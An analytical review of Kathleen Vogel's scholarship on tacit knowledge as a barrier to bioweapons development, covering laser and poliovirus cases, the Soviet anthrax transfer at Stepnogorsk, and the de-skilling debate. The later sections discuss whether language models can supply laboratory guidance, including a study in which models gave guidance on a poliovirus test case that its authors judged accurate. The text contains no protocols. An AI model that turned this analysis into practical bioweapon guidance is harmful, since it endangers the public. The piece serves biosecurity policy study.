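# Kathleen Vogel on Tacit Knowledge, Skill and Organisation in Bioweapons Development

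## Vogel's question and the idea of tacit knowledge

Kathleen Vogel is a professor at Arizona State University who studies how governments judge the danger of biological weapons. Much of that judgement depends on how close a group is to having a weapon once it has the published research and can buy the materials. Vogel thinks it may still be a long way off, because laboratory work depends on skills, teams and institutions that documents cannot provide. Her answer draws on the concept of tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people acquire through practice or contact with skilled people and that writing does not fully capture. Codified knowledge is what articles, manuals, protocols and databases contain.

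Vogel trained as a chemist, receiving a doctorate from Princeton in 1998. According to the curriculum vitae published by Arizona State University, Vogel spent 2003 at the US State Department, working on policy towards the facilities and scientists of the former Soviet biological weapons programme. In 2004 Vogel took a post at Cornell in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people make and use scientific knowledge and technology in their social settings. Vogel later moved to North Carolina State University, the University of Maryland and, in 2020, Arizona State. Officials feared a "brain drain" of Soviet weapons scientists to hostile states and terrorists. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* applies STS ideas to that fear, which makes most sense if the scientists know things that their reports leave out.

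### Revolution or evolution

In September 2012 Vogel helped organise a workshop in London where American and British scientists and social scientists met current and former intelligence officers. One panel set out two rival accounts of how biotechnology develops. The fullest description of them used here is in Vogel's 2013 article *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*.

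Gerald Epstein, of the US Department of Homeland Security, presented the "biotech revolution" model. In this model, information, materials, equipment and trained people are spreading through universities and companies around the world, and techniques are becoming cheaper and more familiar. States and terrorists will use what they find, so the threat will grow quickly. Senior officials expressed similar views. In its 2009 strategy on biological threats, the National Security Council predicted that barriers of expertise and cost would keep falling, and James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate in 2013 that dangerous technologies were no longer limited to a few states.

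The history of laboratory methods supports this view. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a companion article to Vogel's, Dennis recalls that the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine for it. A defender of the revolution model can grant that skill used to matter a great deal and still hold that laboratory work requires less of it each decade.

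Paul Martin, a sociologist at the University of Sheffield, presented the "biotech evolution" model. It rests on detailed case studies, some of which followed a biotechnology for 20 to 30 years. Few of the technologies succeeded. Those that did came out of decades of incremental, collaborative research and typically took about 35 years to become useful. Even drug companies, with money and trained staff, struggled to make new methods work for their own purposes, so a small group in an improvised laboratory should find it harder.

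Vogel sides with Martin, and had contrasted the dominant view of biosecurity with an alternative as early as 2008. But the case studies concern commercial products, and Vogel says only that their patterns "may be common" to the life sciences generally. Developers presumably spent some of those 35 years proving a product safe and finding a market for it, which a weapons programme could skip. Vogel's description of the revolution model also needs some care, because she opposes it. She says it assumes that technology follows a fixed linear or exponential path, but a defender could drop that assumption and keep most of the model. The two sides disagree about how much of the necessary knowledge spreads when the documents and equipment do.

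### From Polanyi to Collins

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, quote his best-known formulation, "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi had a political purpose. Dennis explains that he feared state control of science, which he had seen in Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union and which some British scientists were recommending for Britain. If the knowledge that research depends on is personal, officials cannot possess it and therefore cannot run science well.

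An argument for the freedom of scientists does not show how much tacit knowledge a particular task needs, or how long a newcomer takes to acquire it. Harry Collins, a British sociologist, turned tacit knowledge into something a researcher could look for. Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) recounts that in 1970 Collins was wandering around the laboratories of the University of Essex, looking for a master's thesis topic, when he came across a group trying to copy a new kind of laser.

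### Building a laser from the literature

The device was the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970. The equipment cost perhaps £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the ability to build a TEA laser reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and later interviewed at the North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that learned did so by visiting and telephoning a laboratory with a working laser, or by exchanging staff with one. Four of the twelve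 transfers Collins mapped involved someone moving for a longer stay. Two attempts to learn from a person who had "all the particulars" but had never built the laser failed.

Part of the explanation is ordinary secrecy. The early articles served mainly to claim priority, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that researchers publish enough to show they have done something, but never enough to let others do it. Competing laboratories answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing.

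Franker articles would have fixed that, but the builders themselves were unsure what made their lasers work. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British group found such machining impossible. Another British group filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated the loss from not knowing this at perhaps six months and £2,000. The written specification was worse than incomplete because it led people to seek precision they did not need.

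Collins did not claim that building the laser from print was impossible, and someone might even reinvent it without reading anything. He also conceded that the laser was an unusually favourable case for his argument, because the field was new and little of its craft had yet passed into ordinary training. By the time the paper appeared, a much fuller article had been published, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory had set out to build a laser from that article, and had begun by telephoning the authors.

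### The sapphire that would not ring

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, studied a case in which both the science and the skill were in doubt. The quality factor, or Q, of a material measures how slowly its vibrations die away, so a bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Physicists wanted a high-Q material for the mirrors of gravitational wave detectors. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 400 million. Before the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million, and some Western scientists had begun to doubt the Russian figure.

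In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a member of the Moscow team, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group then worked for three weeks with a crystal Checkhov had left them, tried twenty ways of suspending it, and reached a Q of about 20 million. Checkhov then checked the Moscow notebooks and told them the crystal was not as good as he had said. They carried on anyway because working beside Checkhov had convinced them of his skill and honesty. In June 1999, after another week together, they measured a Q above 100 million. One of them later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

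To make the measurement, physicists hang a crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing, and time the decay. The hard part is stopping the vibration from leaking away through the thread. Checkhov taught the Glasgow physicists patience above all. They had tended to accept a figure after a morning of consistent runs, but he would go on for days, making one small change after another. He also accepted a poorer vacuum in trial runs, which halved the two and a half hours they had been spending on pumping before each one. He greased the thread, sometimes by drawing it across his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied this and found that some people's skin was too dry to grease the thread.

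Much of this was already in print. Braginsky and two colleagues had written in a book that a fatty film on the thread was important, and had even named pork fat. The book also had a diagram with a very short suspension, like the one Checkhov used, but a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic. The Glasgow physicists could not tell from the book which details to take literally, how much grease was enough, or how many failed attempts to allow before concluding that the claim was false.

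Personal contact was still not the only route. An Australian group briefly reported an independent replication in July 1999. Collins also thought authors could make some of the missing knowledge explicit by stating how many attempts a result had taken them and how many it still took.

### Kinds of tacit knowledge

The sapphire paper divides what passes between scientists in person into five kinds.

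| Kind | Why it stays off the page | In the sapphire case |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Its holder keeps it back, or the journal has no room | Perhaps the poorer vacuum and the short suspension |
| Mismatched salience | The two sides attend to different things, so one does not tell and the other does not ask | The same two choices, on another reading |
| Ostensive | People have to see, point or feel | How much grease; how much care with the clamp |
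| Unrecognised | Its holder does not know that it matters | Aspects of the thread and the grease |
| Uncognised or uncognisable | People do it without knowing how, as they speak their native language | None passed: both groups already shared it |

This list was available to Vogel in 2006, when the article applying these ideas to biological weapons appeared. Collins's 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* introduced a simpler scheme that is now common in writing on the subject. Jefferson and colleagues describe "weak" tacit knowledge as what someone could write down but has not, because they are unwilling or unable to, or because it is impractical. Most of the 2001 list is of this kind. "Somatic" tacit knowledge lies in bodily skill, which a learner gets only through practice. "Collective" tacit knowledge belongs to a group.

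"Collective" tacit knowledge can mean two things. In a review of Collins's 2010 book, Taber (2013) explains that Collins locates this knowledge in society as a whole, with individuals drawing on it as they draw on a language. Writers on weapons usually mean the know-how of a working team or organisation, which is better called communal tacit knowledge. Vogel notes that scholars also disagree about the nature of communal knowledge. Some treat it as the sum of what the members know, in which case a recruiter could in principle break up a team and reassemble it elsewhere. Others think it grows out of long interaction between specialists and cannot be divided among them.

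These distinctions matter for estimating a threat. A fuller manual, or the right question to the right person, can make weak tacit knowledge explicit. Bodily skill takes time to practise. Indivisible communal knowledge would require a group to build a working organisation of its own.

Collins lists four ways in which a difficult procedure can become routine: people in contact with each other notice what they had left unsaid, scientists explain what had been only habit, the skill spreads from person to person while remaining tacit, or someone packages the procedure in a "turnkey" device, such as the DNA-copying machine. Collins's work therefore gives reasons to ask how far each technique has become routine, but it does not refute the revolution model.

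### The nuclear precedent

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, of the University of Edinburgh, extended the idea of tacit knowledge from lasers and sapphire crystals to weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they used the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that making nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, they argued, the weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented, and a later programme would have to repeat something like the original invention.

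Their best-known evidence, which they summarised for newspaper readers in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), comes from attempts to copy the bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Although Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, they took four years to produce a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

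The Soviet delay reflects missing know-how only partly, since the country also had to create a plutonium industry after a ruinous war, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. Dennis describes an American case without that complication. The Livermore laboratory, founded in 1952 as a second centre for weapons design, had access to all the explicit knowledge of Los Alamos, but its first two tests failed. However, its designers were attempting something new, so inexperience was only part of the cause.

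Neither account calls tacit knowledge a lasting barrier. Dennis expects a lack of it to make a programme fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but doubts that this would stop the programme. Mackenzie and Spinardi concede that people prepared to take short cuts could build a crude nuclear device reasonably quickly.

Vogel's 2006 article applied this argument to biology, where it matters more. A nuclear programme must also obtain plutonium or enriched uranium, which is hard whatever its staff know. Proponents of the revolution model hold that biological materials are becoming available to almost anyone. If they are right about the materials, skill and organisation are most of the remaining obstacle.

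## Why skill and teamwork are hard to transfer: Vogel's argument and cases

Vogel's 2006 article, "Bioweapons Proliferation: Where Science Studies and Public Policy Collide", appeared in *Social Studies of Science*. Jefferson and colleagues credit it with the idea of "communally synthesized tacit knowledge", which different kinds of specialists produce by working together over a long period. The cases below come from other publications in which Vogel developed the argument.

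In her paper on the Soviet "brain drain", Vogel asks what knowledge and skill go into making a biological weapon, and what the answer implies about weapons scientists who might emigrate. After studying a former production site in Kazakhstan, she concludes that a militarily useful weapon is "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure". It also takes skills that the people who did the work built up through experience.

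That conclusion is only partly reassuring. If the skill lies in people, a hostile government gains less by stealing reports but has more reason to hire the scientists who wrote them. Hiring one scientist would help it less if the skill was spread across a group than if that scientist had all of it.

### The synthetic poliovirus

In 2002 virologists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had made infectious poliovirus without using any natural virus. They worked from the published genetic sequence and materials that anyone in their field could buy. That summer the House of Representatives received a resolution expressing serious concern about the publication of such instructions, and many commentators treated the article as a recipe that terrorists could follow.

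Vogel interviewed the researchers for the 2013 book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* and summarised the case in *Studies in Intelligence*. Buying the materials was straightforward, but the team was stuck at one point until its members developed what Vogel calls a "sense" of the visual and other sensory cues that the work was going right. People without that judgement have failed to repeat the experiment, even with the written protocol and free access to the materials. Even the few virologists who specialise in polio have found the skill hard to acquire. Jefferson and colleagues note in their account of the book that the published protocols contain no sign of this difficulty.

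*Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014), drawing on Vogel's book, reports that the Stony Brook virologists thought it important to keep their routines, materials and technicians the same. A postdoctoral researcher who had spent six years in their laboratory could not repeat his own work when he returned to Belgium. His failure is harder to explain than an outsider's because he had the training that outsiders lacked. Vogel would say that the work's success depended partly on the laboratory itself. But this is one person's experience, and he might have failed for more ordinary reasons, such as having less help or less time.

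The interviews also call for some caution, because the Stony Brook scientists had been accused of publishing a recipe and so had a reason to stress how hard the work was. Failures in other laboratories would be better evidence, but Vogel does not say in her article how many groups tried or for how long.

Authors may omit such difficulties without meaning to conceal anything. Vogel quotes the historian of science David Gooding, who observed that once people master a procedure, the skills behind it "drop out of the account". Everyone in the laboratory takes these skills for granted, so they often go unmentioned until an outsider asks about them.

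In 2010, scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genomics research organisation, published an article on a bacterial cell controlled by a synthetic genome. The article mentioned trouble with one stage of the work in two sentences. Drawing on interviews at the institute, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye report that this stage had failed routinely for two years, and that the scientist responsible had asked for a different project. After she had mastered it, a colleague who sat beside her with the same materials and tried to copy her exactly got 20 successes to her 2,000.

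One of Vogel's own cases is an earlier project at the same institute. Ten researchers, with help from three gene-synthesis companies, took several years to build the genome of a small bacterium, which they reported in January 2008. They assembled it one fragment at a time, with many quality checks. Vogel takes this as a sign that larger genomes require more people and resources. This case is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge than the poliovirus case, because the first project of its kind is slow for many reasons and a later team would not have to repeat all the false starts.

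As evidence of a broader problem with reproducing published science, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye also cite the drug company Amgen, which reported in 2012 that it had failed to reproduce 89% of the findings from 53 major cancer papers. That figure should carry little weight here. Some of those attempts may have failed because the original finding was wrong, whereas nobody doubts that the Stony Brook virus existed.

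### What a team knows

The Belgian researcher's failure points to communal tacit knowledge, which specialists develop by dealing with one another. Each learns what the others need, which of their results to trust and whom to ask when something goes wrong. They write little of this down, and much of it would make no sense to outsiders.

Work can divide quickly even in a student project. Jefferson and colleagues cite a study of one undergraduate team in iGEM, an international competition in which students design and build biological systems. One member had planned to do both computer modelling and laboratory work, but gave up the laboratory work after a few weeks because there was no time to learn the basics. Knowledge, time and space soon separated the sub-teams, and as the deadline approached, the students kept to the tasks they already knew because switching would have meant teaching someone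 else.

When such a team breaks up, its members take only their personal skills with them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026), in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that the communal knowledge then tends to disappear. A former member may remember the procedure perfectly but no longer have the colleague who noticed when it was drifting. Personal skill also decays unless people practise it and pass it on, as Tucker notes in *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* (2011).

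Vogel adds a form of know-how that belongs mainly to managers, which Benjamin Sims, an STS scholar at Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls "transactional knowledge". She describes it as the organisational and management skill needed to coordinate the practices of several technical communities so that each contributes to a larger goal. A project can employ an excellent microbiologist and an excellent engineer and still stall if nobody knows when one's work is good enough for the other to use. Sims presented the idea in a 2007 conference paper on the nuclear weapons complex, with MacKenzie and Spinardi's word "uninvention" in its title.

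Vogel studied the organisational side of bioweapons development with Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a specialist in weapons proliferation at George Mason University, and in 2010 they published "The Social Context Shaping Bioweapons (Non)Proliferation". *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) summarises the findings of their joint and separate work on the American, Soviet and Iraqi programmes. Every stage, from research through production to testing, needed its own organisation and division of labour, and different people had to learn to cooperate at each one. Success in the laboratory therefore did not lead smoothly to a weapon. One Soviet project to develop a single bacterial strain took 20 years and involved three institutes, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye.

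Secrecy makes this cooperation harder. The laser builders whom Collins studied learned by visiting and telephoning one another, which people hiding from the police or foreign intelligence can seldom do. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that most covert programmes start with little relevant expertise and then organise themselves to avoid detection in ways that also hinder learning.

A group might try to avoid the problem by recruiting or coercing a complete team of experts. Tucker raises this possibility and reports Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's reply that even such a team would have to adapt the technology. That is probably right, but experienced people who already work well together should adapt it faster than a group starting from nothing, so the need to adapt is mainly a reason to expect delay.

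### The anthrax weapon at Stepnogorsk

The Soviet Union tried to transfer an entire anthrax weapon from the institute in Russia that had designed it to a facility at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that had to produce it. *Opening up the secret city of Stepnogorsk* (2010) recounts how the Soviet government hid much of its biological weapons programme for almost 30 years behind Biopreparat, a network of civilian biotechnology facilities that included the one at Stepnogorsk. Vogel's 2013 book includes a case study of Soviet anthrax weapons development, but the chronology here comes from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley.

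The Russian side sent samples and extensive protocols, but the staff at Stepnogorsk could not produce the weapon with these materials. A team from the facility that had designed it came to Kazakhstan to work beside the staff and filled the gaps in their knowledge. Adapting the process to the plant, the knowledge available there and local conditions still took another three years of experiments and tests. The transfer took five years in all, and the resulting weapon differed from the Russian original. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the facilities assigned to produce the Soviet smallpox weapon also needed its designers on site.

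This case is stronger evidence than Collins's laser case in one respect. The Canadian laboratory had competitors and published with them in mind, whereas the Russian institute and Stepnogorsk belonged to the same state programme. The institute's documents were not enough even though it had every reason to want the transfer to succeed.

The transfer of tacit knowledge explains only part of the five-year delay, however. The designers' know-how had reached Kazakhstan by the start of the last three years, but nobody yet knew how the process would behave in that plant, and the two groups had to find out by trial. Any manufacturer who moves a delicate process to a new factory has to do something similar. Better documents might have saved perhaps two years.

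### How far the cases reach

Documents and materials were not enough at Stepnogorsk or for those who tried to repeat the Stony Brook experiment. These cases contradict the assumption on which much of the alarm in 2002 rested, but they do not show that every smaller project must fail.

There are only a few cases, and researchers reconstructed parts of them from interviews. The cases are also unlikely to be a fair sample, because sociologists have little to write about when a laboratory follows a published protocol and succeeds at the first attempt. Jefferson and colleagues, who share most of Vogel's views, admit that scholars in science and technology studies (STS) tend to stress complexity and the social side of science because this justifies the need for their expertise.

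The Soviet programme was also meant to produce a reliable product in quantity, and much of the organisation Vogel describes served that purpose. A small group content with a small, crude attack could do without some of it, but would have fewer people and less money. Tucker separates states, terrorist organisations and individuals for this reason, and thinks states are generally better at assembling and keeping the teams required. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that access to technology was not the main obstacle in either state or non-state programmes.

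Jefferson and colleagues count three confirmed attempts by terrorists to use biological agents against people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a well-equipped laboratory and an extensive scientific library, tried repeatedly between 1990 and 1995, and made nobody ill. The Rajneesh cult did make people ill in Oregon in 1984, and the anthrax letters of 2001 caused at least 22 infections and five deaths. So small attacks can succeed, though none of these came near the effect that a state programme aimed for. Aum's failure fits Vogel's argument well, since the cult had the equipment and the literature, but it is only one case.

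Summarising the research, Vogel writes that moving a technology to a new place often requires its inventor to be there, but that people sometimes manage without the inventor, with more difficulty and over a longer time. The cases are better evidence that a lack of personal help causes delay and raises the chance of failure than that it makes success impossible. Laboratory methods have also changed a great deal since these cases, as the poliovirus experiment dates from 2002 and the Soviet transfer from before 1991.

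### What Vogel asks of intelligence analysts

An obstacle that only delays a programme still matters to intelligence analysts, who have to judge how long the delay will be. Vogel criticises how American agencies have made that judgement. Her 2013 book, according to Georgia Tech, draws on case studies and interviews with analysts and policymakers. One case study concerns the mobile weapons laboratories that American intelligence wrongly believed Iraq had. Vogel argues that unexamined assumptions led to failures in how officials produced assessments, interpreted them and used them in policy.

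The government's usual response to such failures was to look for more technical expertise. In 2006 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence set up the Biological Sciences Experts Group, whose members are outside specialists in the life sciences and biological weapons. It hired them through a scheme originally designed to bring other disciplines, typically the social sciences, into the CIA. Vogel found no indication that the group had hired any historians or social scientists.

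Public reports had the same gap. Marris and colleagues searched six influential reports on synthetic biology and biosecurity, the oldest from 2004, and did not find the term "tacit knowledge" in any of them. The bird flu controversy of 2011 and 2012 shows how this omission could affect a decision. An American advisory board had to judge whether publishing two experiments would help terrorists. It interviewed the lead authors and various influenza experts but, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, not the scientists and technicians who had done the bench work. They were the people most likely to know how hard the experiments would be to repeat.

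Vogel's alternative is sociotechnical assessment, which judges a threat by people, skills and organisations as well as materials and information. Analysts would look at particular people in a particular place, with the materials and working habits they have, rather than at what a technology makes possible in general. Vogel wants them to find out how long the necessary tacit knowledge takes to develop and under what conditions, what training and management it requires, and how it spreads or why it doesn't.

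Two other items on Vogel's list would help analysts avoid both underestimating and overestimating the difficulty of the work. She recommends studying the causes of failure, which researchers too often overlook. Someone who reads only about successes will think the work is easier than it is. She also recommends studying how tacit knowledge becomes codified. This should help analysts notice if a skill is passing into manuals, kits or machines, even though that would support the revolution model she opposes.

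Vogel proposes mixed teams for this work. A "red team" of outsiders would challenge the agencies' technical assumptions, and a permanent unit within the counterproliferation community would combine technical and social expertise. Vogel bases the unit on a 2005 study for the Intelligence Science Board, which recommended teams whose members share responsibility for one large piece of analysis. The Biological Sciences Experts Group could also include experts from more disciplines. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center recommends new ways of obtaining expert knowledge that would reduce the distrust between scientists and intelligence agencies.

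Vogel still takes the danger seriously. In an article about research on new disease strains, Vogel (2016) wrote that "We've been lucky so far" and warned that the luck could run out unless threat assessments improved. But her method is hard for analysts to use. Some of the case studies behind the evolution model took decades, while an analyst may have weeks to report on a new technology. Vogel could interview the Stony Brook virologists about their work, which an analyst can rarely do with a hidden weapons team. She makes her red-team proposal conditional on enough resources and authority for in-depth analysis. Even with both, analysts would often have to infer a group's skills from indirect signs, such as whom it has recruited, where they trained and how long they have worked together.

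## The case that written knowledge is becoming enough

Most of Vogel's critics accept that skill was once a serious obstacle to making biological weapons, but argue that the obstacle is shrinking. Their earlier argument concerned de-skilling, in which tools, kits, services or automation reduce the skill a task requires. The later one concerns language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions and give instructions. Some who make the later argument doubt that tacit knowledge was ever a necessary barrier.

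### Engineering without the craft

In *What rough beast?* (2009), Mukunda, Oye and Mohr applied the de-skilling argument to synthetic biology, whose practitioners hope to build organisms from standard genetic parts. Genes affect one another in ways that are hard to predict, so altering several at once takes experience. If a part behaved the same way wherever an engineer put it, someone with less experience could do the work.

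Researchers interviewed eight leading figures in synthetic biology and biosecurity, and later asked more than 30 people narrower questions. Every synthetic biologist among the eight named de-skilling as one of the field's most important features. One of synthetic biology's founders said it was "a major goal for me to remove that lore".

Mukunda and colleagues agree with Vogel that tacit knowledge is one of the most significant barriers to the spread of biological weapons, and they cite the synthetic poliovirus as work that depended on it. But they describe synthetic biology as "a sustained, well-funded assault" on the need for such knowledge. If it succeeds, more people will be able to engineer organisms, and ordinary laboratories will find it much easier to repeat what the best ones have done.

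This is better evidence of what synthetic biologists wanted than of what they had achieved. People building a technology have reason to say it will be easy to use, and Jefferson and colleagues point out that Mukunda and Oye were then working for Synberc, the American research centre most committed to this programme. In the 2009 article, Mukunda and colleagues concede that biotechnology had so far largely failed to remove the need for tacit knowledge, and they expect synthetic biology to give attackers only modest advantages in the medium term.

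### How a skill passes into a product

A French field gun illustrates the process. During the First World War, France sent American factories the secret blueprints of its 75mm gun, but the factories could not make good enough guns until French workmen came to show them how. Mukunda and colleagues argue that today a sophisticated automated factory would need only an emailed design file.

The article presents this as tacit knowledge becoming explicit, but that is only part of what happened. Much of the French workmen's skill passed into machine tools and the firms that build and maintain them, rather than into writing. The factory's staff never learn the old skill because they no longer need it.

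Biologists can avoid learning a skill in much the same way. A laboratory can buy a machine that performs the task, buy a kit of prepared materials, or pay a company to do the work. Tucker quotes Gerald Epstein, the proponent of the revolution model, who wrote in 2008 that methods once confined to a few top research groups were becoming "commoditized" in this way. Undergraduates and even advanced high-school students could already use several techniques that were more than 20 years old.

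De-skilling is a harder problem for Vogel's argument than better manuals would be. The laser builders and the staff at Stepnogorsk struggled to acquire a skill, but someone who buys a product that replaces the skill does not need to acquire it. However, a product helps only with the task its maker designed it for, and the supplier may refuse an order. Companies that make DNA to order have adopted voluntary guidelines on what they will supply.

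### What the products leave to the user

Jefferson and colleagues replied to Mukunda and colleagues in 2014, after a workshop with scientists, policy experts and social scientists at King's College London. Synthetic biologists at the workshop accepted that standard parts and machines reduce dependence on a few craftsmen at some stages of production, but denied that the whole job becomes easy. Engineers build aeroplanes from well-understood parts, but a member of the public still cannot build one and fly passengers in it. Some of the work may become more complex and require new skills.

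The comparison is fair for someone who wants to design a new organism, but less fair for someone who only wants to use a finished product, since passengers do not need to know how to build an aeroplane. How much de-skilling helps a group therefore depends on how much of its project it can buy ready-made.

In 2009, students in the iGEM competition were supposed to build with standard parts from a shared registry, but an ethnographer who followed two teams found that many of the parts did not work reliably and that the students had to repeat experiments again and again. Amateurs in a Manchester community laboratory had trouble even measuring out tiny volumes of liquid. The more experienced among them said this had taken weeks to learn, which would slow a beginner down but not stop a determined one.

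In 2006 Tucker and Raymond Zilinskas predicted that the tools of synthetic biology would end up in commercial kits that amateurs could obtain. By 2011, when he weighed the two sides, Tucker thought de-skilling was real but uneven. Companies could supply DNA, but a federal advisory board had described some of the later laboratory work as "somewhat of an art". Kits did not always remove the need for tacit knowledge, because the user still had to fit them to a particular experiment.

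Tucker also had a historical reason for caution. The historian Helen Anne Curry found that between 1925 and 1955, agricultural interests promised that new ways of producing mutations would soon let amateur gardeners breed their own plants. The methods did produce new roses and orchids, but amateurs never took them up as promised. But one failed prediction is weak evidence about the next technology, and Tucker's examples include techniques that did become routine.

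Some of the evidence can support either side. Since 2006 the *Journal of Visualized Experiments* has published films of laboratory techniques. Tucker took this as a sign that tacit knowledge was becoming more important, because authors needed film to show what they could not write. But a viewer who learns from a film has acquired some of that knowledge without meeting its author. Tucker left the wider question open and asked for research into why some techniques stop requiring skill while others still need it.

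Vogel herself replied in *Revolution versus evolution?* (2014). She interviewed specialists in the branches of synthetic biology that matter most for security and asked what they needed to know to do their work. According to *The Devil's in the Details*, NC State's account of the article, even experienced specialists often had trouble repeating published results in their own fields. Vogel inferred that non-experts probably could not use a journal article as a blueprint for a weapon. In her view, harmful use would take time, teams of experts, funding and forms of organisation that nobody has yet worked out.

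Vogel's interviews are good evidence about recent research, where specialists are most likely to struggle, but weaker evidence about older methods that companies have since turned into products. She acknowledged that researchers had hardly studied the hands-on work and training needed to repeat synthetic biology experiments, or what would happen as the field moved into the marketplace. The gap in knowledge about the market weakens her case more, because skills are mostly turned into products by companies.

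### Putting the skill into words

A language model can only tell people what to do. It does not handle the materials, so it cannot remove the need for a skill as a machine can. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the American research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that such instructions may be enough.

The argument begins with people who completed difficult technical projects alone and without formal training, and the example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself from online sources. The next claim is that words can convey laboratory work, and the evidence offered is past efforts to document how scientists construct viruses. The last claim is that language models can supply the words. If these claims are right, a model could give a motivated person much of the guidance that a student gets from colleagues, and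 safety assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a barrier are falsely reassuring.

Brent and McKelvey's argument depends heavily on how they define tacit knowledge. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia author, they define it as what people cannot easily put into words, so anything put into words stops being tacit. They divide the supposed tacit-knowledge barrier into separate capabilities and ask whether a model could give guidance on each.

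This is a useful test of a vague claim, because someone who says that a task needs tacit knowledge ought to be able to say which part can't be described. But describing a skill does not give it to the reader. A book can explain accurately how to ride a bicycle, and the reader will still fall off at first. Brent and McKelvey could reply that a patient person will practise, which is often true. The skill is still an obstacle, though, and its size depends on how long the practice takes and how clearly the learner can see what went wrong.

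The Norwegian case also proves less than they need. One success refutes the claim that such work always requires formal training or a teacher, but it does not show that lacking them is seldom a serious obstacle, because nobody knows how many people tried something comparable and gave up. Security researchers study the people who succeeded, much as sociologists of science tend to study the experiments that were hard to repeat. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, his notes also show that following instructions was not enough and that he repeatedly had to deal with unexpected problems. He seems to have acquired tacit knowledge by himself, which Vogel and Collins both allow is possible.

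Moreover, his project was chemical. Brent and McKelvey assert that it was more complex than the laboratory work animal viruses require. Complexity may be the wrong measure, since living material can change or become contaminated as people handle it. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that both the American and the Soviet weapons programmes at times faced contamination problems they could not overcome. A self-taught chemist's success is therefore weak evidence about what a self-taught biologist could do.

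Brent and McKelvey supported their claim about language models by questioning three models from 2024 about a test case involving poliovirus, and they judged the guidance accurate. *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, the version they released in June 2025, already warned that it might be too late for better tests of models to help much. The models available now are considerably more capable. But Brent and McKelvey assessed only the text of the answers, which nobody tried out in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised laboratory trial, found that strong results on written tests may overstate how much a model helps with laboratory work.

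### Whether a novice can use the advice

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that people who think AI can overcome the tacit knowledge barrier treat tacit knowledge as merely tips that scientists could have written down. She accepts that some of it is, but the rest includes skills people do not know they have, a team's communal knowledge, and an organisation's habits, including how it divides up work and whether it lets people learn from mistakes. A model might describe a well-run laboratory very well without giving a group the skills and habits needed to run one.

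She also argues that a novice cannot tell good advice from bad. Recent experiments have found critical errors in AI-generated protocols that a non-expert would miss, and even a correct protocol needs adapting to where it is used. Experts can judge the advice better but still have to check it in the laboratory.

The objection about errors will weaken if models make fewer of them. The objection about local conditions is weaker against a model than against a printed protocol, because the user can describe a problem to the model and ask what to do. This makes a model more like the telephone calls that helped Collins's laser builders than like the articles, which were not enough. But learning from someone who had never built the laser did not work, and a language model has not built one either, although it may have been trained on accounts by many people who have. Part of the skill is also noticing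 what matters, which a novice must do before they can describe a problem to the model.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, still counts limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts. It adds that users with basic university training may benefit more from AI models than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. This is only partly reassuring, because many people have studied some biology at university.

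### Knowledge that stays in conversation

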